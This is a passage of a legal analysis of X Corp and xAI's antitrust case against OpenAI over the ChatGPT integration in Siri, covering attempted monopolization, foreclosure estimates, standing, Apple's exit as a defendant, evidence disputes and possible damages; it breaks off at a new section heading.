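To prevail on the attempted monopolization claim, X Corp and xAI must prove that OpenAI engaged in anticompetitive conduct with specific intent to monopolize a defined market and a dangerous probability of success. They do not have to prove that OpenAI already has monopoly power.

Intent will be hard to prove from the deal alone, because OpenAI had the ordinary aim of reaching more users. Messages in which OpenAI discussed how exclusion from Siri would hurt other chatbots would be much better evidence. A jury may also infer intent from conduct that had no sensible business purpose except to exclude rivals. Intent is still easier to prove than the conspiracy count, because X Corp and xAI need to show only what OpenAI intended, and only in its own market.

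Attempted monopolization requires a lower market share than actual monopolization. In *Domed Stadium*, the Fifth Circuit said that a share below 50% can support an attempt claim if other features of the market, such as high barriers to entry or weak competition, make a monopoly likely. Courts generally judge that likelihood as of the time of the conduct, so OpenAI's later decline is not a complete defense, but it is good evidence that OpenAI was never very close to a monopoly.

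The attempt count would help X Corp and xAI most if the jury accepted the chatbot market and the unlawful conduct but doubted the 80% figure. This could easily happen if OpenAI persuades the jury to count apps. Apptopia put ChatGPT's share at 69.1% in January 2025, the month after the iPhone launch, which is slightly below the share the Fifth Circuit usually expects for monopolization. X Corp and xAI could then argue that OpenAI was close to a monopoly and used the Apple deal to try to secure one.

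X Corp and xAI would also lose the attempted monopolization count if they lost on most other issues. If the market includes Google Search, ChatGPT's share is probably too small even for an attempt claim. If the jury finds that rivals could expand easily, OpenAI had no dangerous probability of monopolizing the market. And if the contract left Apple free to add other chatbots, the attempt count fails for the same reason as Count 4.

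## How much business rivals lost, and whether X Corp and xAI can claim for it

Even if OpenAI's contract with Apple was exclusive, X Corp and xAI lose unless the contract closed a large enough share of the chatbot market to rivals, which lawyers call foreclosure. X Corp and xAI estimate that share at up to 55%, but they count every request people make to Siri, including requests to set timers and make phone calls. They must also show that they lost business because of the deal. xAI's claim that it did is plausible, but X Corp's is much weaker.

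### How courts measure foreclosure

The leading case is still *Tampa Electric*. A Florida utility had agreed to buy all the coal for a new power station from one supplier for 20 years. The Supreme Court said that an exclusive contract is unlawful only if it forecloses competition in a substantial share of the relevant market. It upheld this contract because the utility's purchases were less than 1% of the region's coal. Judges must also consider the companies' relative strength and the contract's likely immediate and later effects on competition. The Fifth Circuit used the same test in *Apani*, the bottled water case from Lubbock, but that claim failed on market definition, so the share did not affect the outcome.

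No percentage is decisive. The *Microsoft* court said that Section 1 usually requires foreclosure of roughly 40% or 50%. In *Stop & Shop v. Blue Cross* (2004), the federal appeals court in Boston thought foreclosure below 30% or 40% was unlikely to be a concern. X Corp and xAI could cite *Standard Oil v. United States* (1949), in which the Supreme Court found 6.7% enough, but Standard's main competitors had similar contracts with their own gas stations. Here, nobody alleges that other phone makers signed exclusive deals with OpenAI.

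Restrictions that affect a high percentage of the market may still be harmless if rivals have other ways to reach customers. In *Omega Environmental v. Gilbarco* (1997), a maker of gasoline pumps stopped its distributors from carrying other brands, which affected about 38% of the market. The Ninth Circuit found this lawful because rivals could sell directly to gas stations and the distributors could leave on 60 days' notice. In *United States v. Dentsply* (2005), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against the dominant American maker of artificial teeth, which had barred its dealers from adding rival brands. Rivals could sell directly to dental laboratories, but the court found that direct sales were a poor substitute for the dealers.

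Siri looks much more like the pump distributors than the tooth dealers, because most people get a chatbot directly from the company that makes it, through an app or a website. Grok grew from under 2% to about 15% of the app market in a year without being in Siri.

It is harder to judge how long the deal kept rivals out. ChatGPT was the only outside chatbot in Siri for at least 21 months, which is a long time in this industry, but the public does not know how soon Apple could have ended the contract. The deal may also have mattered less toward the end. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Google's AI would go into an updated Siri, which would not have to pass as many questions to ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) called the announcement bad news for OpenAI.

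### The 55% figure

X Corp and xAI set out their main estimate in paragraph 104 of the complaint. They start with 1.5 billion Siri requests a day and allege that the deal gave OpenAI exclusive access to "up to 55 percent" of potential chatbot prompts. They are adding the Siri requests to the prompts that people send to chatbots directly. If N is the number of direct prompts a day, in billions, then:

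1.5 / (1.5 + N) = 0.55

N = 1.5 × 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 1.23

The 55% therefore implies about 1.23 billion direct prompts a day. That figure was reasonable for late 2024, when Sam Altman said ChatGPT users were sending more than a billion messages a day, but it was out of date when the plaintiffs sued. In July 2025 OpenAI told Axios that ChatGPT was receiving 2.5 billion prompts a day. Using that number lowers the 55% to 37.5%, even before adding prompts to other chatbots.

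The Siri number is a bigger problem because people mostly use voice assistants to set timers, call someone, play music or check the weather. Siri handles these requests itself, so no chatbot company lost them to OpenAI. No public source gives the share of Siri requests that would suit a chatbot, so the lower rows of this table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Siri requests suited to a chatbot | Number a day | Share of all prompts, with 1.23 billion direct prompts | Share of all prompts, with 2.5 billion direct prompts |
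|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the plaintiffs' assumption) | 1.5 billion | 55% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 300 million | 19.6% | 10.7% |
| 10% | 150 million | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| 5% | 75 million | 5.8% | 2.9% |

If the plaintiffs' own count of direct prompts is right, about 55% of Siri requests would have to be suitable for a chatbot for foreclosure to reach 40%. If there were 2.5 billion direct prompts, foreclosure would stay below 40% even if every Siri request were suitable.

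The true share is probably lower still, because Siri also runs on watches, speakers and older iPhones that could not use the ChatGPT feature. If 10% of requests suited a chatbot and a quarter of those came from a device with the feature, that would be 37.5 million a day, or about 3% of all prompts, using the plaintiffs' number for direct prompts. The figure of 1.5 billion Siri requests a day is also worldwide, while the complaint is mainly about the United States.

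X Corp and xAI can reasonably answer that people asked Siri for simple things partly because it was bad at difficult ones, so past requests may understate what people would have asked an assistant with a good chatbot built in. The word "potential" in the complaint leaves room for this argument. But the plaintiffs would need evidence that people's habits changed once ChatGPT arrived, and the public evidence suggests they changed little.

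### How many requests reached ChatGPT

Neither Apple nor OpenAI has published how many Siri requests went to ChatGPT. OpenAI should be able to produce a count, since its servers answer those requests, and the count would be far more useful to a jury than the 55% figure.

The best public clue to how much business rivals lost is OpenAI's reported disappointment with its Apple partnership. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that the partnership had not brought in the new subscribers OpenAI hoped for, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly mulls taking Apple to court over ChatGPT’s Siri integration* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI had hired an outside law firm to consider options including a lawsuit and a formal notice that Apple had breached the contract. Android Authority's *Apple’s ChatGPT deal might be getting messy just as Gemini moves in* (2026) says OpenAI had also expected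 deeper placement in Siri. Thurrott's *OpenAI Wants to Break Up With Apple Over Unfruitful Siri Integration* says OpenAI wanted to rework the partnership or end it.

Nine months after the Apple deal was announced, Palazzolo had already questioned whether it had done OpenAI much good, in *How Good Is The Apple Deal for OpenAI?*

These reports cover money rather than the number of prompts, and millions of people could have used ChatGPT through Siri without paying for it. Still, heavy use should have led to some subscriptions, so weak sales suggest modest use.

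The design of the feature also supports this. Gotechtor, a small technology blog, wrote in May 2026 that ChatGPT answered in Siri only when the user said its name, and that the answers were shorter than in the ChatGPT app. The first claim may be overstated, because at launch Siri could also offer ChatGPT without being asked. In iOS 27, though, the Siri app opens on Apple's own assistant, and users have to switch to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*).

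OpenAI's unhappiness with the deal supports its argument that the deal took little business from anyone. But if OpenAI accused Apple of breach, it would have to say which promises Apple broke. If Apple promised ChatGPT a prominent place in Siri, that would help X Corp and xAI show that the contract did more than add an optional feature. Such a promise would not prove exclusivity, since Apple could promote ChatGPT and still add Grok.

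### Whether more prompts make a better chatbot

X Corp and xAI argue that a modest number of prompts can matter a great deal because of scale. A developer learns from prompts what people want and where its chatbot fails, and uses them, along with users' ratings of the answers, to train the next version. Better answers attract more users, who send more prompts, so the company that started with the most users pulls further ahead.

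This kind of argument is less convincing for chatbots than for search engines, where Judge Mehta accepted it in the Google case. A search engine learns directly from its users' clicks, which show which pages answered which queries, and it needs a huge number of queries to learn about the rare ones. A language model gets most of its ability from large collections of text and from training exercises before any customer uses it. User prompts help later, when the developer refines the product, so xAI would have to show that the extra prompts from Siri would have made a noticeable difference at that stage.

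xAI's own advertising will not help its case. In July 2025, a month before it sued, xAI launched Grok 4 as "the most intelligent model in the world". That was marketing, and a model can do well on tests without being pleasant to use, but OpenAI will certainly ask how a company short of essential data built it. xAI could also train on public posts on X, which other chatbot companies did not have on the same terms.

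OpenAI promised not to train on requests from people without a connected account, which interrupts this cycle at the training stage. Those requests used OpenAI's computing power but gave it no training data, and people with connected accounts could still opt out of training.

X Corp and xAI could argue instead that the harm lies in what rivals were denied, regardless of what OpenAI gained. But Apple would probably have asked xAI for similar privacy terms before letting Grok into Siri, so xAI could not have trained on most of those requests either. xAI might still have gained users who liked Grok in Siri and then downloaded the app. Losing those customers would be an ordinary kind of harm, and easier to prove than a loss of training data.

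iPhone owners could also use Grok outside Siri, through its app, its website or X. xAI received those prompts under its own terms, and they were probably more valuable for training than anonymous requests through Siri.

### xAI's right to sue

A private plaintiff in the Fifth Circuit must meet three requirements, which the court applied in *Pulse Network v. Visa* (2022):

- **Injury in fact.** The defendant's conduct caused the plaintiff a real loss.
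- **Antitrust injury.** The loss flows from the harm to competition that makes the conduct unlawful.
- **Proper plaintiff status.** Nobody else is in a better position to sue.

Pulse runs a debit card network and alleged that Visa, a much larger competitor, had fees and rules that drove merchants away from smaller networks. The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of antitrust injury, but the Fifth Circuit revived part of it. A competitor that loses sales because of exclusionary tactics is usually the kind of plaintiff that can sue under antitrust law. xAI fits that description, since Grok competes with ChatGPT and xAI says the deal shut Grok out.

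*Doctor's Hospital of Jefferson v. Southeast Medical Alliance* (1997) also supports xAI's right to sue. A Louisiana hospital had lost its place in a health insurance network to a competing hospital. The Fifth Circuit held that it could sue, because antitrust injury depends on the plaintiff's own position in the market and not on whether competition as a whole suffered. The hospital still lost because it had not shown harm to competition in the wider market, and the same could easily happen to xAI.

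xAI cannot claim for all of its losses. In *Brunswick*, a company that made bowling equipment had taken over some failing bowling centers, and a local competitor claimed the profits it would have earned if the centers had closed. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the competitor had lost those profits to increased competition. In *Atlantic Richfield v. USA Petroleum* (1990), the Court held that a company cannot claim for sales it loses to a competitor's low prices unless those prices are predatory.

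Suppose an iPhone owner tried ChatGPT in Siri because it was free and convenient, liked it, and never looked at Grok. xAI lost a possible customer to competition. It can claim for that loss only if an unlawful restriction kept Grok from competing for that customer in Siri. This requirement could remove a large part of xAI's claim, because ChatGPT would have been in Siri with or without exclusivity.

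### X Corp's right to sue

X Corp does not make a chatbot. In paragraph 190 of the complaint, the plaintiffs describe it as a user of chatbots and argue that a weaker Grok makes X less attractive because Grok is built into the app.

Customers can often sue, and courts sometimes interpret that category broadly. In *Blue Shield of Virginia v. McCready* (1982), a patient sued because her insurer would pay for psychotherapy from psychiatrists but not from psychologists. The alleged plot targeted psychologists, but the Supreme Court let her sue because harming patients like her was the means of carrying it out. X Corp's loss is less direct, because keeping Grok out of Siri did not require harming X.

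The Supreme Court set the limit a year later in *Associated General Contractors v. California State Council of Carpenters* (1983). A carpenters' union accused an association of building contractors of pressuring others to give work to nonunion firms. The Court held that the union was not a proper plaintiff after considering how direct the injury was, how speculative the damages were, whether several plaintiffs might collect for the same loss, and whether someone closer to the harm could sue instead.

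X Corp does badly on all of these. xAI is closer to the harm and is already suing. Both companies have the same owner, so a loss that xAI suffers because Grok is weaker may be counted again as a loss to X Corp. Another obstacle is that doing business with a company in the affected market does not by itself establish antitrust injury. In *Jebaco v. Harrah's* (2009), the plaintiff rented berths to riverboat casinos and earned a fee for each gambler, and the Fifth Circuit held that the fees it lost because of an alleged deal between casino companies were not an antitrust injury.

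X Corp might do better to present itself as a seller of Grok, which it included in paid subscriptions to X. If people canceled those subscriptions, or never bought them, because ChatGPT was in Siri, X Corp lost revenue of its own, which is a more concrete loss than having a less attractive app. OpenAI could still argue that X Corp only distributed xAI's product and that xAI is the right company to bring the claim.

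X Corp's most distinctive argument was the super app theory, under which X was itself a target and X Corp did not have to sell phones to sue. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2007), the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, let Novell sue over harm to its word processor and spreadsheet, although neither competed with Windows. Novell alleged that Microsoft had attacked them because popular programs that ran on other operating systems would weaken the Windows monopoly. X Corp makes a similar argument about X and the iPhone.

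But Novell was suing Microsoft, the company with the monopoly to protect. In X Corp's case that company was Apple, so the theory fit most naturally in the counts against Apple alone. To use it against OpenAI, X Corp would have to prove that OpenAI and Apple shared a plan to protect the iPhone.

The claim also depends on a long chain of events. X Corp would have to show that the deal deprived Grok of prompts, that the missing prompts made Grok worse, and that a worse Grok made X less useful. It would then have to show that X lost a real chance of becoming a super app as a result, and that this chance was worth money. OpenAI can dispute any of these steps. X Corp would also have to show how far it had got with payments and the other services a super app needs, since courts are wary of compensating a company for a business it had only planned.

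X Corp's position is weaker after the settlement because Apple was the defendant with the clearest reason to hold it back, although the legal test for suing OpenAI has not changed. If Pittman rules that X Corp cannot sue, xAI's claims can still go to trial, but no jury could award damages for X's lost advertising or subscriptions.

### Separating the deal from other causes of loss

xAI does not have to prove that the deal was the only reason people chose other chatbots. The Supreme Court said in *Zenith Radio v. Hazeltine Research* (1969), an earlier round of the litigation that produced the 1971 ruling on releases, that unlawful conduct needs to be only a material cause of the injury. OpenAI cannot escape just by showing that Grok had other problems.

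xAI does have to keep those problems out of its calculation. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld part of a verdict against AT&T but ordered a new trial on damages, partly because MCI's study had not separated the losses caused by unlawful acts from those caused by lawful competition. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), a class action in which the damages model covered four theories of harm after the judge had accepted only one. If xAI's experts built a single estimate for Siri and the App Store while Apple was still a defendant, they may now have to take it apart.

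| Why Grok lost a user | Whether xAI can claim against OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The contract stopped Apple from adding Grok to Siri | Yes, if the restriction was unlawful and Apple would otherwise have added Grok |
| Apple was free to add Grok and chose not to | No |
| Apple ranked Grok low in the App Store or reviewed it slowly | Only if this was part of the same plan |
| The user liked having ChatGPT in Siri | No, because ChatGPT could lawfully have been there anyway |
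| The user disliked Grok | No |

The first row depends on what Apple would have done without any restriction, and xAI may find that very hard to prove. Technical obstacles are unlikely to be the main problem. According to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, OpenAI offered during the January dispute over source code to drop arguments that adding Grok was infeasible, so far as they related to that code. X Corp and xAI turned the offer down. The magistrate judge told them they still had ample opportunity to show feasibility by other means.

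Apple may not have been willing to work with Grok. According to MacRumors, it told the court that the plaintiffs were in effect demanding that it work with every chatbot "regardless of quality, privacy or safety considerations". A jury may think that Grok raised such concerns. In July 2025 xAI apologized after Grok posted antisemitic comments on X, and Apple, which is protective of its brand, would probably have taken that into account.

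On the day Apple announced its deal with OpenAI, Musk wrote on X that if Apple built OpenAI into its operating system, "Apple devices will be banned at my companies". OpenAI quoted the post in its February brief to show that Musk already expected litigation. It can also use the post to suggest that Apple had its own reasons for not wanting Musk as a partner. The post doesn't prove that Apple would have rejected Grok forever, and Apple might well have accepted it as one option among many.

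Even then, Grok would have shared Siri with ChatGPT and probably with Gemini and Claude. If 150 million Siri requests a day suited a chatbot, as in the illustration, and Grok had won the same share of them as it had of web visits in December 2025, 2.9%, it would have received about 4.4 million a day. With its 15.2% share of the app market, it would have received about 23 million. These numbers are generous because they assume that every request came from a device with the feature and that the user wanted a chatbot's answer. They are equivalent to between 0.4% and 1.9% of 1.23 billion direct prompts.

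xAI could produce better evidence from its own records. At launch the ChatGPT feature worked on the iPhone 15 Pro but not on the ordinary iPhone 15, which Apple had released at the same time. If Siri took users from Grok, Grok should have grown more slowly on the Pro than on the ordinary model. Buyers of the two phones differ in income and interests, so the experts would have to adjust for that, and they could not use the Grok app's own history from before the feature arrived, because xAI released the app a month later. It would still be a far better test than the 55%.

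A slower rate on the Pro would show only that Grok lost some users because ChatGPT was in Siri. The experts would then have to estimate how many of those users Grok would have kept if Apple had offered it alongside ChatGPT, because only that part of the loss comes from exclusivity.

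## Evidence and witnesses from Apple as a nonparty

Apple left the case about six weeks after discovery was due to end, so both sides should already have most of the evidence they need from Apple. Its exit matters more for the trial, because Apple now has less reason to send its executives to Fort Worth, and X Corp and xAI will find it harder to use Apple's statements against OpenAI.

### What Apple had to hand over

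On 13 May 2026 Judge Ray of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled on requests that X Corp and xAI had made to Apple. He ordered Apple to produce relevant documents from Craig Federighi, its software chief, who had probably been a key decision-maker on the ChatGPT integration. He also ordered it to produce documents about its Google deal that mentioned possible exclusivity for an AI provider, because OpenAI was relying on that deal in its defense. Apple had until 17 June to produce both sets. It also had to keep producing "weekly integration reports" until 31 July, the discovery deadline.

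Apple's documents are the most likely to show why it left Grok out of Siri. MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025) reports that the complaint alleges xAI "sought an integration" with Apple's AI features and Apple refused. Apple's internal messages about that refusal could show whether a promise to OpenAI contributed to it.

Judge Ray refused to add Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, because the plaintiffs had not shown that his files would contain anything new. He also refused a broad request about smartphone competition, which covered Apple's plans, iPhone sales and market share. That refusal hurts what remains of the smartphone theory. X Corp and xAI can get market shares from research firms, but only Apple's files would show whether it feared super apps. South Korea also rejected a request for documents from Kakao, which runs a super app, according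 to 9to5Mac's *xAI accused of destroying evidence in antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI*.

The evidence Apple produced remains available after its exit, subject to the protective order that controls who may see confidential material in the case. Such orders usually restrict the material to the case in which it was produced, so OpenAI probably can't use Apple's confidential documents from Fort Worth to defend itself against Apple in California.

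### New requests to Apple

Because Apple is now a nonparty, X Corp, xAI and OpenAI need a subpoena under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to demand documents from it. A simple request is enough only between parties. They also can no longer send Apple written questions or ask it to admit facts, because the rules allow this only between parties. A party must correct earlier responses that turn out to be incomplete, but Apple can argue that its duty to do so ended in September.

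If Apple fights a subpoena for documents, the dispute would normally start in the federal court for the place where the documents are due, probably Northern California, where Apple is based. The judge there must protect Apple, as a nonparty, from significant expense.

The deadline is a bigger obstacle. Unless Judge Pittman has extended discovery again, anyone who wants more from Apple must persuade him that there is a good reason for asking late. OpenAI may have one if it had counted on Apple to bring an executive to the trial, and it could ask to record that person's testimony now.

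OpenAI has also lost an ally in pretrial disputes. *Apple, OpenAI Say X Is Refusing To Allow Some Depositions* (Brewer, 2026) reports that Apple and OpenAI jointly complained in May that X Corp was refusing to schedule its employees' depositions (sworn questioning before trial). Apple probably cannot share the two companies' joint legal strategy with Musk's lawyers, though. The Fifth Circuit recognized in *In re Santa Fe International* (2001) that communications between co-defendants and their lawyers can be privileged, and one company generally cannot give up that protection for the other.

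### Apple's executives at the trial

A subpoena can generally require people to testify at trial only within 100 miles of where they live, work or regularly do business in person. Apple's headquarters in Cupertino, California, is well over 1,000 miles from Fort Worth.

This limit also applied while Apple was a defendant, because since 2013 Rule 45 has made no exception for a party's executives who live and work in another state. But a company accused of causing billions of dollars in losses usually wants its executives to defend it before the jury, and Apple no longer has that reason to send anyone.

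Apple employees in Texas are easier to compel to testify at trial, because a subpoena can require them to attend anywhere in the state if the trip would not cost them much. The side that calls them can offer to pay for it. Apple has a large campus in Austin, but the people who negotiated the ChatGPT deal probably work in California.

Testimony by video link may not avoid the distance limit on subpoenas. In *In re Kirkland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that the limit applies even when a witness would testify remotely. That decision binds the federal courts in California, where an Apple executive would probably challenge the subpoena.

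The jury will probably see recordings of Apple's witnesses. Rule 32 lets either side play the deposition of a witness who is more than 100 miles from the place of trial, unless that side arranged the absence. X Corp and xAI can use these recordings against OpenAI if OpenAI had notice of the deposition or its lawyers took part.

It is not clear which Apple executives gave depositions. *Apple Fights X's Bid To Depose Cook Over OpenAI Deal* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that Apple asked the court in April to protect Cook and another senior executive from questioning. Press reports do not give the outcome. The court did allow X Corp additional depositions, but on 29 May it ordered X Corp to offer 20 of its own employees in return, with the judge writing that "sauce for the goose is sauce for the gander" (quoted in Eslinger, 2026, *'Sauce For The Goose'*).

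Relying on recordings probably hurts OpenAI slightly more than the plaintiffs, because Federighi could have told jurors in person that Apple always meant to add other chatbots, and a live witness is usually more persuasive than a video. But X Corp and xAI can't expect the judge to tell jurors to hold Apple's absence against OpenAI. In *Herbert v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1990), the Fifth Circuit rejected the old rule that let a jury assume a missing witness would have hurt the side that failed to call him.

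### Using Apple's statements against OpenAI

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that someone offers to prove that what it says is true. Courts usually exclude it because the other side can't question the speaker in front of the jury. An opposing party's statements are exempt, including those its employees make about their work, so X Corp and xAI can still use OpenAI's internal messages and the OpenAI executive's testimony about ChatGPT's market share.

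While Apple was a defendant, its statements also qualified as those of an opposing party, but only against Apple. In a joint trial, jurors could have heard them, though Judge Pittman could have told jurors to ignore them when deciding whether OpenAI was liable. With Apple out of the case, X Corp and xAI need another basis for admitting each statement.

Suppose an Apple manager had written to a colleague in 2025, "We can't add Grok this year because we promised OpenAI." A real email like that would be among the best evidence the plaintiffs could find. If the manager confirmed the promise from personal knowledge in a deposition, the jury could watch the recording. Otherwise, the plaintiffs would have to rely on one of the hearsay rules to get the email admitted.

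The co-conspirator rule is the most promising. It treats a statement by a defendant's co-conspirator as the defendant's own if the speaker made it during the conspiracy and to advance it. The co-conspirator doesn't have to be a party to the lawsuit. Under *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), the judge decides whether it is more likely than not that these conditions are met. The judge may consider the statement itself, but the plaintiffs also need other evidence that the conspiracy existed and included both Apple and OpenAI.

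The plaintiffs may not have to prove an unlawful conspiracy to use this rule. In *United States v. El-Mezain* (2011), a criminal case about a charity accused of funding Hamas, the Fifth Circuit said that the rule can cover a lawful joint venture. The public ChatGPT deal might therefore be enough to connect the two companies. The rule also requires that the statement advanced their shared project, which is harder to show. An email instructing a colleague to turn xAI away might meet that requirement, but casual talk about the deal would not.

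The exception for business records covers routine records that someone with knowledge made at the time. Apple can certify them in writing, so no witness has to travel. The weekly integration reports are good candidates if Apple prepared them for its own use and not for the lawsuit. They may show how many requests Siri passed to ChatGPT. The manager's email would probably not qualify, because a one-off explanation of a decision is not a routine record.

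Another exception covers a speaker's intentions at the time. It might let in the part of the email about not adding Grok this year, since that describes a plan. The part about a promise matters much more to the plaintiffs, but it would probably stay out. In *United States v. Cohen* (1980), the Fifth Circuit held that this exception does not cover a speaker's account of why he feels or thinks as he does.

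OpenAI can use the same exception for Federighi's public remark in June 2024 that Apple looked forward to adding other models. It will have more trouble using Apple's other helpful statements. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Denies Harming Musk’s xAI by Teaming Up With OpenAI* (2025) reports that Apple's lawyers told the court on 30 September 2025 it was "widely known that Apple intends to partner with other generative AI chatbots", but a lawyer's argument is not evidence. Eddy Cue's testimony about why Apple rejected Google's terms will also be hard to use, because X Corp and xAI had no chance to question him in the Google case.

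The contract itself should raise no hearsay problem because its words create obligations. The jury can read it to learn what Apple and OpenAI agreed to.

### What the jury may hear about the settlement

Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the use of a settlement to prove or disprove a disputed claim or its value. X Corp and xAI can't argue that Apple settled because the ChatGPT deal was unlawful, and OpenAI can't argue that X Corp and xAI settled because their case was weak. The rule also covers what the companies said during the negotiations. The Fifth Circuit applied the rule to settlements with other defendants in *Belton v. Fibreboard* (1984), an asbestos case.

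A judge may allow evidence of a settlement for some purposes, such as showing that a witness is biased. If an Apple executive testified in Fort Worth and helped Musk's companies, OpenAI could ask whether the settlement had influenced the testimony. It would not know the terms, because Pittman refused to let it see them. He could limit the questions if he thought they would mislead the jury.

The bias exception matters much less for recorded testimony. Witnesses deposed by the end of July testified while Apple was still a defendant, before the September settlement. X Corp and xAI can point out, without mentioning the settlement, that those witnesses had a reason to defend the deal at the time.

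### The discovery disputes with OpenAI

OpenAI has won most of the reported disputes over its own and the plaintiffs' evidence. In January 2026, X Corp and xAI asked the court to make OpenAI finish producing documents, use their search terms and hand over its source code. The parties resolved almost all of these requests except the one for source code. The plaintiffs argued they needed the code to show that Apple could have built Grok, or several chatbots at once, into the iPhone.

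On 22 January, Judge Ray of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused to order OpenAI to give the plaintiffs its code. He found the code irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok, and said that even if it were relevant, the plaintiffs should first have tried to get what they needed from less sensitive material. OpenAI said it had already given them technical documents about the software interfaces. The ruling kept OpenAI's most sensitive information from a direct competitor and probably did little harm to the plaintiffs' case, because technical feasibility is not the hardest part of it.

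The same hearing left open whether OpenAI had to search the files of Jan Leike, its former head of alignment (research on making AI systems behave as people intend). The court's orders describe a request for documents, though Law360 reported a dispute over a deposition. X Corp and xAI said Leike had probably sent or received relevant documents. OpenAI called the request a fishing expedition because he had worked on a separate project. According to 9to5Mac, the court sided with OpenAI in early February, citing his "lack of involvement in the Apple AI implementation" and the timing of his departure. Leike had left in May 2024, the month before OpenAI announced the Apple deal.

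OpenAI's own motion of 2 February was much more serious. It accused xAI of destroying evidence through messaging apps that delete messages automatically. Its main evidence was the sworn statement of xAI's former finance chief, who said senior leaders discussed business "almost exclusively" on one such app, Signal. In its brief, OpenAI asked the court to:

- treat X Corp and xAI as having admitted that their executives used such apps for matters relevant to the case;
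- order them to stop using disappearing messages for business;
- allow a neutral expert to investigate what they had deleted.

OpenAI also wanted to keep harsher penalties available, including dismissal of the case. Under Rule 37(e), a judge can dismiss a case over lost electronic messages, or tell jurors to presume the messages were unfavorable, only after finding that a party meant to keep them from its opponent.

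The former finance chief's statement is strong evidence about Musk's habits, because he exchanged these messages with Musk. But he worked at xAI only from April to July 2025, and he now works for OpenAI. OpenAI's argument that the duty to keep messages began in June 2024 is weaker, because Musk's threat on the day of the Apple deal to ban Apple devices from his companies is not the same as planning to sue. The duty is much clearer for the last weeks before the lawsuit. The plaintiffs were still producing text messages and messages from XChat, X's messaging service, in May 2026, so at least some had survived.

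No ruling on this motion has been reported. A June summary of the case by MacTech (2026) listed the accusation without an outcome. If Pittman tells jurors to presume that the missing messages were unfavorable, that instruction could badly damage xAI's claim that the deal hurt Grok.

OpenAI has since obtained another source for some of Musk's communications. In the May order, Judge Ray told X Corp and xAI to produce relevant documents from Musk's Tesla and SpaceX email accounts, reasoning that Musk controlled them. Pittman upheld the order and refused to pause it, according to MacTech.

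### Apple's trade secret suit against OpenAI

Apple and OpenAI were still partners on ChatGPT when Apple filed its trade secret suit in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). They were also still co-defendants in Fort Worth. The suit names two former Apple employees who now work at OpenAI, hardware chief Tang Tan and engineer Chang Liu. It is about OpenAI's planned devices rather than Siri, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that it does not center on AI models.

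OpenAI denies the allegations. On 13 October Judge Davila ordered it to produce some documents faster and called Apple's worries about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reported that the next day he said he was "highly likely" to bar the use of Apple's information. Hours earlier, OpenAI had accused an employee who had returned to Apple of sending more than a hundred of its confidential files to personal accounts. Apple said it had found no evidence of this.

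The two sides then reached an agreement, which Davila approved on 16 October. OpenAI and the other defendants promised not to use Apple's confidential information and to let Apple's expert inspect copies of devices and accounts that held it. This made Apple's request for an injunction unnecessary. No court has ruled on whether anyone took trade secrets, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026).

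### Which side Apple is likely to help

Apple has not said publicly whether it will help either side at the Fort Worth trial, so its likely behavior can only be inferred. The trade secret suit gives Apple a reason to welcome trouble for OpenAI, which helps X Corp and xAI. But if an Apple witness testified against OpenAI, OpenAI could use that suit to show bias.

Apple also has good reasons to keep defending the ChatGPT deal, and that defense helps OpenAI. A verdict against OpenAI would not bind Apple, which is not a party, but a finding that the deal was unlawful could encourage other chatbot companies to sue Apple. Apple has told the court that the agreement was not exclusive, so its executives would damage their own credibility and the company's if they said the opposite in March.

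Even Apple's commercial dispute with OpenAI may help OpenAI in the Fort Worth case. If OpenAI brought the breach-of-contract claim it was reportedly considering in May, Apple would want to show that it had promised OpenAI as little as possible. That position fits OpenAI's antitrust defense, since a contract with few promises is less likely to have kept Grok out of Siri.

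## What OpenAI could have to pay, and what a court could order

If OpenAI loses in March, it could owe three times the loss its deal with Apple caused, minus whatever Apple has already paid. X Corp and xAI are asking for billions of dollars in damages and for an injunction, a court order about future conduct. The damages are now the bigger threat to OpenAI, because no order against OpenAI alone can put Grok into Siri.

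### Treble damages, fees and interest

Jurors decide how much X Corp and xAI lost, and the Clayton Act then requires the judge to triple that amount. In the Fifth Circuit, nobody may tell jurors about the tripling (*Pollock & Riley v. Pearl Brewing*, 1974), since they might reduce their award to compensate. OpenAI would also have to pay the plaintiffs' reasonable legal fees. If X Corp and xAI lost, federal antitrust law would not require them to pay OpenAI's fees.

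Interest starts on the day of the judgment, at a rate based on one-year US Treasury yields, and compounds annually, according to Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers. At an assumed 4%, a year of appeals on a US$2.8 billion judgment would cost OpenAI about US$112 million in interest. Interest for the period before the judgment is much less certain and depends partly on whether a defendant deliberately delayed the case.

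The Texas claims are worth less than the federal ones. Under the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*, plaintiffs recover only their actual damages unless the jury or judge finds that the conduct was "willful or flagrant". A plaintiff who wins federal damages can't collect again under Texas law for substantially the same conduct. The state claims therefore add money only if the federal claims fail, and in that case the state claims will usually fail too.

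OpenAI could recover its legal fees under the Texas code. A judge must award them if a damages claim was groundless and the plaintiff brought it in bad faith or to harass. OpenAI has called the lawsuit harassment from the start, but a claim strong enough to reach a jury is unlikely to count as groundless.

### Why OpenAI could owe Apple's share

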